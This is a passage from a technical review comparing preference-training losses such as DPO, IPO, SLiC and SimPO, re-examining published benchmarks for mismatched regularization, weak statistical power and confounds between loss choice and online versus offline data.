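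The paper groups the curves into pairwise and pointwise methods and reports no difference between DPO and IPO within the pairwise group. This is consistent with the stronger version of the claim, that the two losses share a frontier, but the test is weak. Six values of β give few points per method, the confidence intervals overlap, and the paper has no table of DPO's and IPO's scores at equal KL. IPO's sweep also stopped at stronger regularization than DPO's. By the expansion, IPO's lowest τ of 0.0007 corresponds to a DPO β of 0.0028, whereas DPO's sweep continued to 0.001. The comparison therefore covers DPO better than IPO at high KL, where over-optimization should be worst.

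### The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses

Differences among the eight methods remained after tuning. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the four pairwise methods scored between 26.8% and 28.3% on AlpacaEval 2, and the four pointwise methods scored between 20.8% and 23.2%. The pairwise mean was 5.1 points higher.

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to assess the gap between the two groups of four methods. The test counts how many of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four produce a gap at least as large as the actual one. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the actual grouping gave the largest gap of all 70 on AlpacaEval 2 (with and without length control), ArenaHard and MT-Bench, so p = 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest value the test can return. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the gap in length-controlled win rate was only half a point (p = 0.057),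 and there was no gap on MT-Bench.

The test treats each method as an independent observation, which overstates the strength of the evidence because the methods within a group are similar. The four benchmarks also judge the same models, so they are not four separate confirmations. Still, averaging each method's three best settings shows the same pattern as comparing the peaks. At 8 billion parameters, every pairwise method's average is at least 2.9 points above every pointwise method's.

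A more controlled comparison keeps the score fixed and changes only how it enters the loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues did this on the mathematics task with two scores from other papers, AlphaPO and a forward-KL variant of DPO. Qwen 14B solved 31.6% of problems when trained with the pairwise version of AlphaPO and 29.2% with the pointwise version. With the forward-KL score, it solved 28.4% with the pairwise version and 27.5% with the pointwise version. For Qwen 7B, the two versions differed by 0.3 points or less on both scores.

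These results support the advantage of pairwise losses on the larger model, but they fit less well with the paper's conclusion that the choice of score is secondary. The pairwise forward-KL method did worse than all four original pointwise methods and trailed DPO by 4.4 points, about three times the average gap between the pairwise and pointwise groups at that size. Researchers already knew that this score performs poorly, so a fairer conclusion might be that the choice matters little among scores that work well.

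Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to prompt-specific bias, in which a model's scores for all responses to a prompt can be high or low together. This shared shift doesn't affect a pairwise loss, but ASFT's pointwise loss, −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l), also requires the rejected response's score to be negative. If the preferred response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 2, the slopes of this loss with respect to the two scores are −0.05 and +0.88, which sum to +0.83. Training therefore lowers the pair's average score even though the ranking is already right. A model with limited capacity then uses some of it to center the scores for each prompt instead of learning which responses are better.

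In one experiment, small neural networks with one to eight hidden units learned to rank pairs of artificial responses. In one condition, both responses to half of the prompts got the same bonus of 0.9. Without the bonus, every loss reached the same accuracy. With it, the results overlapped for networks with one hidden unit, pairwise losses did better with three, and the results for all the losses converged again above four. Each result is an average over 1,000 runs, so the pattern in this toy problem is solid.

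Applying this explanation to language models takes more interpretation. Gorbatovski and colleagues liken the smallest network to the 3-billion-parameter model on general instructions, the middle one to the 8-billion-parameter model, and the largest to the 3-billion-parameter model on the easy summaries. The gap should therefore appear only at intermediate difficulty. The results fit this prediction, but it would be hard to refute, because a tie can mean that the task was either too easy or too hard. In the trained language models, they measured a higher bias for the pairwise methods at 8 billion parameters, as predicted, but the results in the other two cases were mixed.

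DPO's logistic loss and IPO's squared loss are both pairwise, so the 5-point gap between pairwise and pointwise methods is relevant to the choice between them only as a check on the benchmarks. With the same models, data and judges, DPO and IPO scored within 1.4 points of each other. Since the same setup showed a 5-point gap elsewhere, their similar scores are not just due to AlpacaEval 2 being unable to distinguish 8-billion-parameter models.

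### An IPO result that changed after a correction

An earlier sweep by Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for preference training, shows how an implementation detail can be mistaken for a property of the loss. *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms* describes the sweep, which compared DPO, IPO and KTO, a method that can learn from responses labelled individually as good or bad. Hugging Face trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr on UltraFeedback and OpenHermes on OpenOrca data, using each method with ten values of β from 0.01 to 0.9 and a fixed learning rate, for 60 runs in total.

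Hugging Face's blog post *Preference Tuning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization Methods* (2024) reports that, after a correction to its IPO code, IPO performed about as well as DPO, and both did better than KTO. IPO had looked like the weaker loss before the correction. After consulting the method's inventors, Hugging Face concluded that the code should have averaged the log-probabilities over the tokens of each response instead of summing them.

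The correction can be read as a change in regularization. If both responses have L tokens, averaging divides ρ by L, so the loss pulls the summed margin towards L/(2τ) instead of 1/(2τ). For 200-token responses, τ = 0.1 then gives a target of 1,000 instead of 5. In the original code, the targets in the sweep ran from 0.6 to 50. Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that the best target for summed log-probabilities on UltraFeedback was 500, ten times the top of that range. With averaging, the range for 200-token responses becomes roughly 110 to 10,000, which includes 500. IPO may therefore have performed poorly because regularization was too strong throughout the sweep, and a much smaller τ might have fixed this without changing the code.

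When the two responses differ in length, though, averaging can change the sign of the margin as well as its scale. Suppose the log-probability of a preferred response of 300 tokens has fallen by 30 relative to the reference policy, and that of a rejected response of 100 tokens by 20. The summed margin is −10, which implies that the model has moved in the wrong direction, but the averaged margin is −0.1 + 0.2 = +0.1, which implies the right one. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (2024) treats the choice between summing and averaging as separate from the choice of the function f. Hugging Face's corrected comparison therefore tested a squared loss on one margin against a logistic loss on a different one. Gorbatovski and colleagues list both DPO and IPO as methods without length normalization, so the tie they found between the two is cleaner evidence about f.

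## Comparisons at default or partly tuned settings

Many teams cannot run a full sweep, so they use the same regularization coefficient β for every method or search only a short list of values. Either shortcut can make equally good losses appear to differ, because the same β regularizes some losses more strongly than others. It can also hide a real difference, especially when scores vary a lot between training runs.

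### Twenty methods with five seeds each

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 alternatives on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Li used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and built the preference pairs from its own attempts at the training problems. Li trained the model five times with each method, using different random seeds, and counted how many of 1,319 test problems each trained model solved. The runs were short, at about 150 updates of eight pairs.

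The table shows DPO and four of the alternatives. The intervals follow from Li's means and standard deviations.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Lead over DPO, with 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.1 (1.3 to 6.9) | 0.013 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.6 (−0.2 to 5.4) | 0.061 |
| Hinge | 49.87 | 2.43 | +0.1 (−3.3 to 3.5) | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
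| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.5 (−14.7 to −8.3) | < 0.0001 |

Li applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so significance required p below 0.0026. No method was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one point, compared with about 50 points for model size, and recommends plain DPO.

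SimPO's result is weak evidence about margin losses, because SimPO changes the margin and keeps DPO's logistic function. The result may also reflect a poor setting. Li says the methods ran at their published defaults, but lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO, where γ is a target that the scaled margin should exceed. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), who introduced the method in *SimPO*, recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5.

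SimPO's margin is the difference in average log-probability per token between the preferred and rejected responses, and the loss has a target margin of at least γ/β. At Li's setting the target is 5, which would make the preferred response's tokens about 150 times as likely on average as the rejected one's. At the settings Meng and colleagues chose, it is between 0.12 and 0.8. With a target of 5, the loss is nearly linear over any realistic margin, and SimPO has no reference policy to limit how far the model moves. However, the same setting gave the best score of any method at 7 billion parameters, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

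### What five seeds can detect

A p-value above the threshold does not show that two methods are equal. IPO's interval runs from slightly worse than DPO to more than five points better, and the hinge loss could be three points better or worse than DPO. Showing that two losses perform within a point of each other would require the whole interval for their difference to lie between −1 and +1.

With five seeds per method, the chance of detecting a gap of 0.8 standard deviations is about 20% at the usual threshold and about 2% after the Bonferroni correction, not 80% as Li states. Li also equates 0.8 standard deviations with one point, but the standard deviations are mostly near 2, so a one-point gap is only about half a standard deviation and even harder to detect.

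The next table shows how large a true gap must be for an 80% chance of detecting it, if scores have a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Seeds per method | One comparison | Nineteen comparisons, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 points | 6.8 points |
| 10 | 2.6 points | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 64 | 1.0 point | 1.4 points |

Li's design could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more. The gaps between DPO and IPO in the tuned comparisons are all smaller than that, and so is the gap of about five points between pairwise and pointwise losses.

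Comparing every method with DPO alone also misses differences among the others, because DPO ranked twelfth of the 20. Even without SimPO and AlphaPO, the two lowest, the methods' averages have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the remaining 18 methods were equally good, seed noise would give a standard deviation of about 1.1 and would very rarely produce one of 2.4. Li's own results therefore suggest that some methods differ at their default settings, although most of the methods change more than the function f, and tuning might remove the differences.

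### Seeds that did not change the training data

That calculation and Li's significance tests both assume that the five runs of each method were independent, but many may not have been. The seed should have changed the order of the training data, but a bug in Li's code kept it the same in every run. For 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs ended with exactly the same loss.

The source of the variation in the results is unclear. Every method has a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points, yet Li generated answers without random sampling, so identical models should have scored the same. In another part of the study, DPO did score exactly 51.18% with three different seeds. If the variation came from evaluation rather than training, the significance tests did not measure how much retraining changes the score.

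Li fixed the bug and retrained five of the methods with three seeds each. IPO scored 52.5%, 52.2% and 52.0%, and DPO scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%. IPO leads by 3.2 points on average, with p of about 0.01 in a t-test on these six runs. Three runs per method give a poor estimate of the variation, but this is better evidence that the two methods differ than the 100-run comparison is that methods perform equally.

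The rerun also conflicts with the estimate that the choice of loss changes scores by about one point. That estimate fits the scores from before the fix, when DPO, IPO and KTO were within 1.2 points of each other. Changing the data order moved DPO's score from 51.2% to as low as 48.2%, so a comparison based on one run per method could easily be wrong by a few points.

### The same β for DPO and IPO

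IPO's lead in the rerun may come from stronger regularization. Li set the coefficient to 0.1 for both methods and wrote IPO in its original form, where τ = 0.1 gives a target margin of 5. By the small-margin expansion, DPO at β = 0.1 matches a squared loss with a target margin of 20, so IPO was regularized about four times as strongly. Running DPO at β = 0.4 would test this explanation.

At 7 billion parameters the order reversed, with DPO at 83.9% and IPO at 81.4%. These runs predate the fix, so each method effectively saw the data in only one order. The gap is 33 test problems, and it shrinks from 2.5 to 1.9 points when the scoring also accepts answers in the wrong format. Li trained the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so size was not the only change. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both methods on a Qwen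 2.5 model of the same size, the two methods' mathematics scores differed by only 0.2 points.

*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) also used a coefficient of 0.1 for every method, with one learning rate and one pass over the data. The study trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback from three starting points: the pretrained model, a version fine-tuned on example chats, and Mistral's instruction-tuned release. GSM8K was one of its 13 benchmarks, so the table can combine its results with Li's.

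| Starting model | DPO (%) | IPO (%) | IPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B (Li) | 33.97 | 34.50 | +0.53 |
| Qwen 1.5B, corrected seeds (Li) | 49.08 | 52.24 | +3.16 |
| Qwen 7B (Li) | 83.85 | 81.35 | −2.50 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on chats (Saeidi and colleagues) | 30.62 | 31.31 | +0.69 |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained only (Saeidi and colleagues) | 36.01 | 19.86 | −16.15 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned (Saeidi and colleagues) | 33.58 | 38.05 | +4.47 |

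Depending on the row, IPO looks much worse than DPO, slightly better, or about the same. The 16-point gap is far too large to come from the choice of test problems, but IPO beat DPO from that same starting point by 4 points on ARC, a set of science questions, and by 1 point on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

IPO's effective regularization in the Mistral runs is also uncertain. Saeidi and colleagues write the loss with summed log-probabilities, which gives a target margin of 5. But they trained with an unspecified version of Hugging Face's library, which switched to averaging over tokens when it corrected its IPO code. With averaging, the equivalent target for 200-token responses would be 1,000. IPO was therefore regularized either about four times as strongly as DPO or about one-fiftieth as strongly.

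### The baselines in the SimPO paper

Meng and colleagues tuned their baselines, and they warn that earlier work may have underestimated how much tuning matters. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B models on UltraFeedback prompts, starting from either a base model fine-tuned on chats or the developer's instruction-tuned release. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on ArenaHard, in percent.

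| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | IPO | SLiC-HF | ArenaHard: DPO | IPO | SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 15.1 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Mistral, instruct | 26.8 | 20.3 | 24.1 | 16.3 | 16.2 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3, base | 18.2 | 14.4 | 12.3 | 15.9 | 17.8 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3, instruct | 40.3 | 35.6 | 26.9 | 32.6 | 30.5 | 26.2 |

DPO beat IPO on AlpacaEval 2 from all four starting points, by an average of 4.6 points. The gap is consistent enough that it is probably not noise. On ArenaHard, DPO's average lead was only 0.8 points, and IPO scored higher with the Llama base model.

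The searches covered different ranges of regularization strength, though. Meng and colleagues tried four learning rates for every method, with β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO and τ = 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for IPO. IPO's target margins were therefore 50, 5, 1 and 0.5. Under the expansion, DPO's settings correspond to targets of 200, 40 and 20. Three of IPO's four settings regularized more strongly than any of DPO's, and its weakest setting was four times as strong as DPO's weakest.

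Neither search included values as low as those Gorbatovski and colleagues later found best on UltraFeedback for models of this size, which were a β of 0.003 to 0.005 for DPO and a τ of 0.001 for IPO. The smallest β tried for DPO was two to three times as large as these values, and the smallest τ tried for IPO was ten times as large. Meng and colleagues observed that a smaller β could improve the AlpacaEval 2 score of the Mistral base model, so DPO's best value for that model was probably at the lower end of the range searched.

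Results on Mistral 7B suggest that tuning matters a lot for IPO. In the SimPO paper, Meng and colleagues used IPO to raise a fine-tuned model's length-controlled score from 8.4% to 11.8%. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same base model, fine-tuning data and preference dataset, and their best IPO run raised the score from 6.9% to 24.5%, the highest of the eight methods they tested, including DPO. Other details of the training and evaluation may have differed too, but IPO's squared loss can clearly do better on this task than it did in the SimPO paper.

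The range of τ may not explain IPO's deficit, however. Meng and colleagues also built their experiments on Hugging Face's training code. If that code averaged log-probabilities over tokens, the four values of τ would give targets of 150 to 15,000 for 300-token responses. That range includes the later best value of 500, so IPO's deficit would have to come from something else, such as the averaged margin itself.

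Too much regularization alone does not explain the GSM8K scores either. An over-regularized model should stay close to its starting point and keep more of its mathematical ability. IPO preserved more accuracy than DPO when training started from the Mistral base model or the Llama instruct model, but on the Llama base model, accuracy fell from 46.3% to 22.7% with IPO and only to 38.7% with DPO.

The evaluation of the Llama base model also slightly favored DPO. Meng and colleagues chose the sampling temperature by trying five values with DPO, then used the best one for every method. A temperature tuned for IPO might have narrowed the gap.

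### SLiC-HF and the hinge loss

SLiC-HF's low scores in the SimPO paper are not a fair test of the hinge loss, because Meng and colleagues tested the original form, which uses raw log-probabilities. They tried four weights for its supervised term, four values of the hinge's margin δ from 0.1 to 2.0, and four learning rates. That makes up to 64 runs, compared with at most 12 for DPO.

Raw log-probabilities depend heavily on length. Suppose a model's log-probabilities average about −0.5 per token. A preferred response of 200 tokens then scores −100, and a rejected response of 300 tokens scores −150. The gap of 50 is far above any δ in the search, so the hinge loss is already zero and the pair has no effect on training. If the longer response is preferred, the model has to make up a deficit of 50 before the loss reaches zero. No δ in the search fixes this, but subtracting the reference policy's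 log-probabilities does, because every pair then starts with a gap of zero.

Liu and colleagues measured how much this subtraction matters. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model with each of three losses: the logistic loss, the hinge loss with reference ratios, and the hinge loss on raw log-probabilities. They used Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data, with preference pairs from three sources. The first was the original human-labelled pairs. For the other two, a reward model labelled responses from the fine-tuned model, either chosen at random or filtered to resemble those of an ideal policy. The table gives each model's win rate against a reference answer, in percent, as judged by a prompted PaLM 2 model.

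| Task and source of pairs | Logistic | Hinge, with reference | Hinge, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human-labelled | 67.7 | 66.6 | 60.5 |
| Summaries, random samples | 69.0 | 68.5 | 67.3 |
| Summaries, filtered samples | 71.9 | 70.8 | 69.3 |
| Dialogue, human-labelled | 24.0 | 22.9 | 15.7 |
| Dialogue, random samples | 39.6 | 36.0 | 30.7 |
| Dialogue, filtered samples | 41.0 | 38.6 | 32.6 |

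Changing the logistic loss to the hinge, with the same margin, lowered the win rate by 0.6 to 3.6 points. Removing the reference policy from the hinge's margin lowered it by another 1.1 to 7.2 points, the larger drop in every row. On dialogue, the source of the pairs had the largest effect. Switching from human-labelled pairs to filtered samples raised the logistic loss's win rate by 17 points. SLiC-HF's weaker results in the SimPO paper are therefore probably due more to the margin than to the hinge.

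On one measure, the logistic loss beat the hinge loss with reference ratios in all six cases, but the other measures do not show the same advantage. Scores from a separate reward model, trained to stand in for the true preferences, were higher for the hinge in three of the six cases. Human raters gave the hinge models higher quality scores on dialogue for every source of pairs, for example 3.60 against 3.37 out of 5 with the filtered samples. The raters never compared the two losses side by side, because each task showed three responses from models trained with the same loss. Liu and colleagues conclude that the losses perform similarly, which seems fair.

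The experiments used the same coefficient, 0.05, for the logistic and hinge losses. This is more defensible than sharing one between DPO and IPO, since the logistic and hinge losses worked best at about the same β in the six-loss sweep. A reward model picked the best checkpoint of each run, which limits the damage from training too long. But only three coefficients were tried, 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5, and only on summaries. The gaps of 2.4 and 3.6 points on dialogue could disappear if the hinge loss had its own coefficient for that task.

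### Reading a comparison table

Converting the coefficients to target margins, 1/(2τ) for IPO in its original form and roughly 2/β for DPO, is a first step in judging whether a table's differences come from the losses or their settings. If one method's search covers targets from 20 to 200 and the other's from 0.5 to 50, the methods had different chances of finding a good setting, even if both searches tried the same number of values. The conversion fails if the code averages log-probabilities over tokens, so checking the code as well as the paper's formula is useful.

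The position of the best value within the search range also matters. If the score falls on both sides of that value, the search has probably found the peak, to within the grid spacing. If the best value is the smallest or largest one tried, the reported score is only a lower bound on what the method can do. When IPO's score is a lower bound and DPO's is a peak, a lead for DPO does not show which loss is better. Papers often list the ranges searched but not the winning values, as Meng and colleagues do for their baselines, so readers cannot tell whether a score is a peak or a lower bound.

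Trying more settings also raises a method's best score by chance. Suppose every setting is equally good and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of 12 runs will then exceed the true mean by about 1.6 points, and the best of 48 by about 2.2. If Meng and colleagues tried every combination in their ranges, they ran DPO 12 times and SimPO 48 times, which would give SimPO an advantage of about 0.6 points. That is small next to SimPO's lead of 4 to 6 points on AlpacaEval 2, but similar to many reported gaps between DPO and IPO.

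The errors reported in a table often leave out the variation between training runs. A remedy that needs little extra compute is to run the sweep with one seed, then retrain only each method's best setting with several new seeds and report those scores. This also removes the advantage of having tried more settings.

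## Comparisons with response pairs sampled during training

Almost every comparison so far used offline training, where the set of response pairs is fixed. No choice of f could therefore stop the model from drifting towards responses outside that set. Online training avoids this problem because the model generates new pairs throughout training and a judge labels them.

When responses are sampled from the model being trained, the quadratic penalty that smooth losses share at small margins has the same gradient as KL divergence, up to a constant factor. Converting β to equalize the penalty across losses should therefore also equalize their KL divergence, which would make the losses more interchangeable than they are offline. At large margins, however, the losses depart from the quadratic in different ways, and online sampling could reveal differences that did not show up with an incomplete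 dataset.

### How each loss restrains the model on its own samples

For the squared loss the correspondence with KL is exact at any margin. Calandriello and colleagues prove that following the expected gradient of online IPO is the same, apart from a constant factor, as trying to increase

P(y beats y′) − τ · KL(π, π_ref)

where y comes from the model in training and y′ from a copy of it that the update treats as fixed. The model learns to beat itself, and IPO's τ is the price it pays per unit of KL divergence. Training comes to rest at the Nash equilibrium of this game, a policy against which no other policy does better once the penalty is counted.

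The other losses can be compared on a pair for which raters are evenly split. There is no preference to learn from such a pair, so the loss, averaged over the two possible labels, only pulls the margin back towards zero. The table gives the strength of that pull. The squared loss uses the coefficient and scale that match DPO at small margins.

| βρ | Logistic (DPO) | Squared, matched | Hinge (SLiC) |
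|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 |

The squared loss (IPO) pulls a margin back harder the further it has moved, as a KL penalty does. The pull of the logistic loss (DPO) and the hinge loss (SLiC) levels off at the same value, so they correct a few responses with extreme log-ratios much less strongly than the squared loss would. If margins grow large, online DPO and SLiC should therefore resemble each other more than either resembles IPO.

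Calandriello and colleagues also prove that, with only two possible responses and the same regularization coefficient τ, online DPO and online IPO have different solutions unless raters split evenly. The solutions can be identical if τ is chosen separately for each loss, so the theorem doesn't contradict the claim that tuning makes the losses equivalent.

When there are more than two possible responses, online sampling changes IPO's target, because each response is compared with the model's own current responses instead of the dataset's. DPO's target stays the same if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, because the RLHF solution is then a fixed point of both online and offline training.

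### A tuned comparison on news summaries

To test these methods, Calandriello and colleagues took a 770-million-parameter T5X model fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts and trained it further on news articles. A 3-billion-parameter preference model labelled each pair with a probability instead of a binary choice, which avoided the problem that unanimous labels cause for DPO.

Besides online IPO, DPO and SLiC, they tested IPO-MD, which samples its pairs from a mixture of the current model and the reference policy. They also tested two reinforcement-learning methods: a regularized policy gradient, which was the common baseline, and Nash-MD-PG, a policy-gradient method for the same kind of game that online IPO solves.

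They tried τ = 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 for each of the three margin losses and evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to 30,000. They then retrained each method at its best setting with three seeds. PaLM 2 judged every seed of one method against every seed of another, on 2,000 fresh prompts each time. The table shows the win rate of the method in each row, in percent, with the standard deviation over the nine comparisons.

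| | Against DPO | Against SLiC | Against the policy-gradient baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 60.8 ± 3.8 | 60.8 ± 2.5 | 79.1 ± 1.2 |
| IPO-MD | 60.0 ± 2.8 | 59.4 ± 2.0 | 77.8 ± 0.4 |
| DPO | | 49.3 ± 4.0 | 72.7 ± 2.0 |
| SLiC | 50.7 ± 4.0 | | 72.8 ± 1.0 |
| Nash-MD-PG | 48.0 ± 4.1 | 47.9 ± 2.9 | 72.9 ± 2.0 |

IPO's lead over DPO is much larger than the offline differences that Tang and colleagues found between the same two losses. IPO's win rate is 10.8 points above an even split, with a standard error of only about 2 points even after allowing for dependence among the nine comparisons, which reuse three models per method. The scores against the baseline are consistent with this lead. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a method that beats the baseline 79.1% of the time should beat one that does so 72.7% of the time in about 59% of direct comparisons.

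Poor tuning is not an obvious explanation. IPO did best at τ = 1 and DPO at τ = 5, both inside the range tested. The ratio of 5 is close to the 4 that the small-margin expansion predicts, so the two losses were regularized about equally strongly, at least near zero margin. SLiC did best at τ = 10, the largest value tried, so its score is only a lower bound on what tuning could achieve. IPO and DPO behaved very similarly at small τ, and IPO's score fell much faster as τ grew, which also fits the theory.

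IPO did better than DPO and SLiC, which were level with each other, as expected from the levelling-off of the pull. However, Nash-MD-PG and the policy-gradient baseline also penalize KL divergence directly, and neither did better than DPO, so an accurate KL penalty can't be enough by itself. Calandriello and colleagues point out that IPO updates the probabilities of both responses in a pair, which under certain conditions makes its gradient less noisy than Nash-MD-PG's. DPO and SLiC update both responses too, so IPO's advantage might come from combining these updates with an accurate KL penalty. Measuring KL divergence and gradient noise for each loss could test this.

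The result covers one small model and one task, as Calandriello and colleagues acknowledge, but it is the strongest evidence so far that the choice of f can matter after β has been tuned.

### Gaps between losses and gaps between data sources

Two other studies ran DPO, IPO and SLiC both online and offline, so the effect of the loss can be compared with the effect of the data. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model of its family, with the much larger PaLM 2-L as the online judge. Human raters scored the resulting Reddit summaries from 1 to 5. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with three seeds per method. It measured how often a reward model scored the output above a reference text, and the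 table shows the average of these rates over the three tasks.

| | Guo and colleagues: offline score | Online score | Xu and colleagues: offline win rate (%) | Online win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.46 | 3.95 | 77.2 | 88.3 |
| IPO | 2.93 | 3.84 | 80.1 | 90.9 |
| SLiC | 3.23 | 3.85 | 82.6 | 89.3 |
| Best minus worst | 0.53 | 0.11 | 5.4 | 2.6 |

Online training raised the score by 0.67 on average in Guo et al. and the win rate by 9.5 points in Xu et al. Both gains exceed the gap between the best and worst loss, whether offline or online. The losses also look more alike online, though much of this in Xu et al. is a ceiling effect. Differences in percentage points shrink as win rates approach 100%, and in log-odds the spread between losses falls only from 0.34 to 0.28.

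Neither study matched the losses' effective regularization. Guo and colleagues used preliminary experiments to choose coefficients of 0.1 for DPO, 1.0 for IPO and 0.002 for SLiC, which correspond to target margins of roughly 20, 0.5 and 500. The online scores were within 0.11 of each other even though these margins span a thousandfold range. IPO's low offline score might simply reflect regularization that was too strong for fixed data.

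The human evaluation was small, however. The percentages of wins, ties and losses fit samples of only 91 posts for DPO, 54 for IPO and 63 for SLiC, or multiples of these. Samples of that size are enough to show that online training helps, because raters preferred the online summaries 64 to 71% of the time and the offline ones at most 8%, with ties making up the rest. But they are too small to distinguish a score of 3.84 from one of 3.95. Scores for different losses also may not be strictly comparable, because raters compared each online model with its own offline version.

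Xu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1 throughout, which gives targets of about 20 for DPO, 10 for SLiC and 5 for IPO. On summaries, the online win rates rose with the strength of regularization, from 77.2% for DPO to 82.6% for SLiC and 83.7% for IPO. The 6.5-point gap between IPO and DPO is well beyond the variation between seeds and exceeds the 5.2 points that DPO gained from online training. On this task, the choice of loss at the default setting mattered as much as the choice between offline and online data, but a larger β for DPO might close the gap.

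Replacing the fixed reference policy with the model that generated the current pairs also improved all three methods, giving average win rates of 93.6% for DPO, 93.7% for IPO and 92.8% for SLiC. This replacement changes the margin but not f, and it added another 5.3 points for DPO.

Switching from offline to online training can change the labels as well as the responses. The offline runs by Guo and colleagues used human judgements of other models' summaries, while their online runs used labels from PaLM 2-L. With Gemini Pro as the judge, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82% of comparisons when the large model provided the labels, but in only 47% with a medium annotator and 36% with the smallest. Label quality therefore had a larger effect than any difference between losses in these studies.

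Xu and colleagues avoided this confusion by labelling the offline and online pairs with the same reward model. But that model also judged the results, so a policy that learned to exploit its quirks would have been rated better. *CroCo* (2026) describes a case where such exploitation may have hurt performance. When a separate reward model labelled the pairs, offline DPO raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average on Danish tasks by about 0.6, while online DPO changed it by at most 0.2.

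The best-controlled evidence on sampling comes from *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, which kept the IPO loss and changed only the source of the response pairs. The online judge was trained on the same preference pairs that the offline runs used, so it added no information about preferences. Online training still gave better quality at the same KL divergence on four datasets, even though the offline runs covered several learning rates and values of β and the online run used a single setting.

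With IPO, saving the pairs from an online run and shuffling them before offline training recovered little of online training's advantage, except on one dataset of chatbot conversations. This suggests that IPO works better when the model trains on its own responses while it is still likely to produce them. Online training also did better than offline training on most datasets with a loss that only imitates the preferred response, but with that loss, training on the shuffled pairs did about as well as training online. The loss can therefore affect how much a model gains from fresh samples, which a simple ranking of loss effects against data effects leaves out.

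A comparison that changes both the loss and whether the data is online can't by itself show which change made the difference. For example, *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) reports that an online variant of IPO beat offline DPO and offline IPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. Its lead over offline IPO is evidence for online data, but its lead over DPO could come from either the online data or the different loss. *Humanline* (2025) summarizes recent work as finding that online methods can reach better performance than offline ones, but need more compute, take longer to train and are less stable.

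### A large benchmark with a narrow grid

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs at Google. They used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and gave each algorithm the same grid, with three values each for the learning rate, the weight of a KL term and one algorithm-specific setting. They placed both DPO and IPO in the top group, alongside several reinforcement-learning methods.

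The win rates against the starting model are less favorable to IPO. The table lists them for the four methods most relevant to this question, as judged by a 2-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter model. GPO is the general convex family that Tang and colleagues introduced.

| | Summaries, 2B judge (%) | Dialogue, 2B judge (%) | Summaries, 7B judge (%) | Dialogue, 7B judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
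| DPO | 62 | 67 | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 66 | 48 | 69 | 51 |
| GPO | 61 | 46 | 64 | 49 |
| SLiC | 48 | 49 | 48 | 52 |

DPO and IPO performed about equally well on summaries. On dialogue, IPO did no better than the model it started from, and DPO's win rate was 18 or 19 points higher than IPO's. With 200 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 5 points, so this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But Spangher and colleagues describe their DPO as online and don't say the same of IPO, GPO or SLiC. If those three learned from fixed pairs, the gap on dialogue could be another effect of the data.

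The judge adds further uncertainty because its accuracy is 70%, according to Spangher and colleagues. If its mistakes were random, even a model that was better on every prompt would win only 70% of the time, and a true lead of 10 points would appear as 4. One of the reinforcement-learning methods scored 75%, so the mistakes can't be purely random. This may be because the judge and the reward model share some preferences, since both are versions of Gemma.

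The sweep also probably did not tune β in the usual sense. The grid was 0, 0.1 and 0.5 for DPO and 0, 0.5 and 1 for IPO, and 0 was often the best value. In the standard formulas, β = 0 would leave DPO with no gradient and give IPO an infinite target margin, so the coefficient must have had some other role. For SLiC, the grid varied the weight of a supervised term, which suggests that the sweep used the original SLiC-HF loss. SLiC's failure to beat the starting model is therefore weak evidence about the hinge loss with reference ratios.

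GPO scored within 5 points of IPO in every column, and both succeeded on summaries and failed on dialogue. This isn't useful evidence that the two losses are interchangeable, because Spangher and colleagues didn't specify which convex function their GPO used, and the GPO family includes IPO's squared loss.

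## Experiments on label noise, loss shape and sensitivity to β

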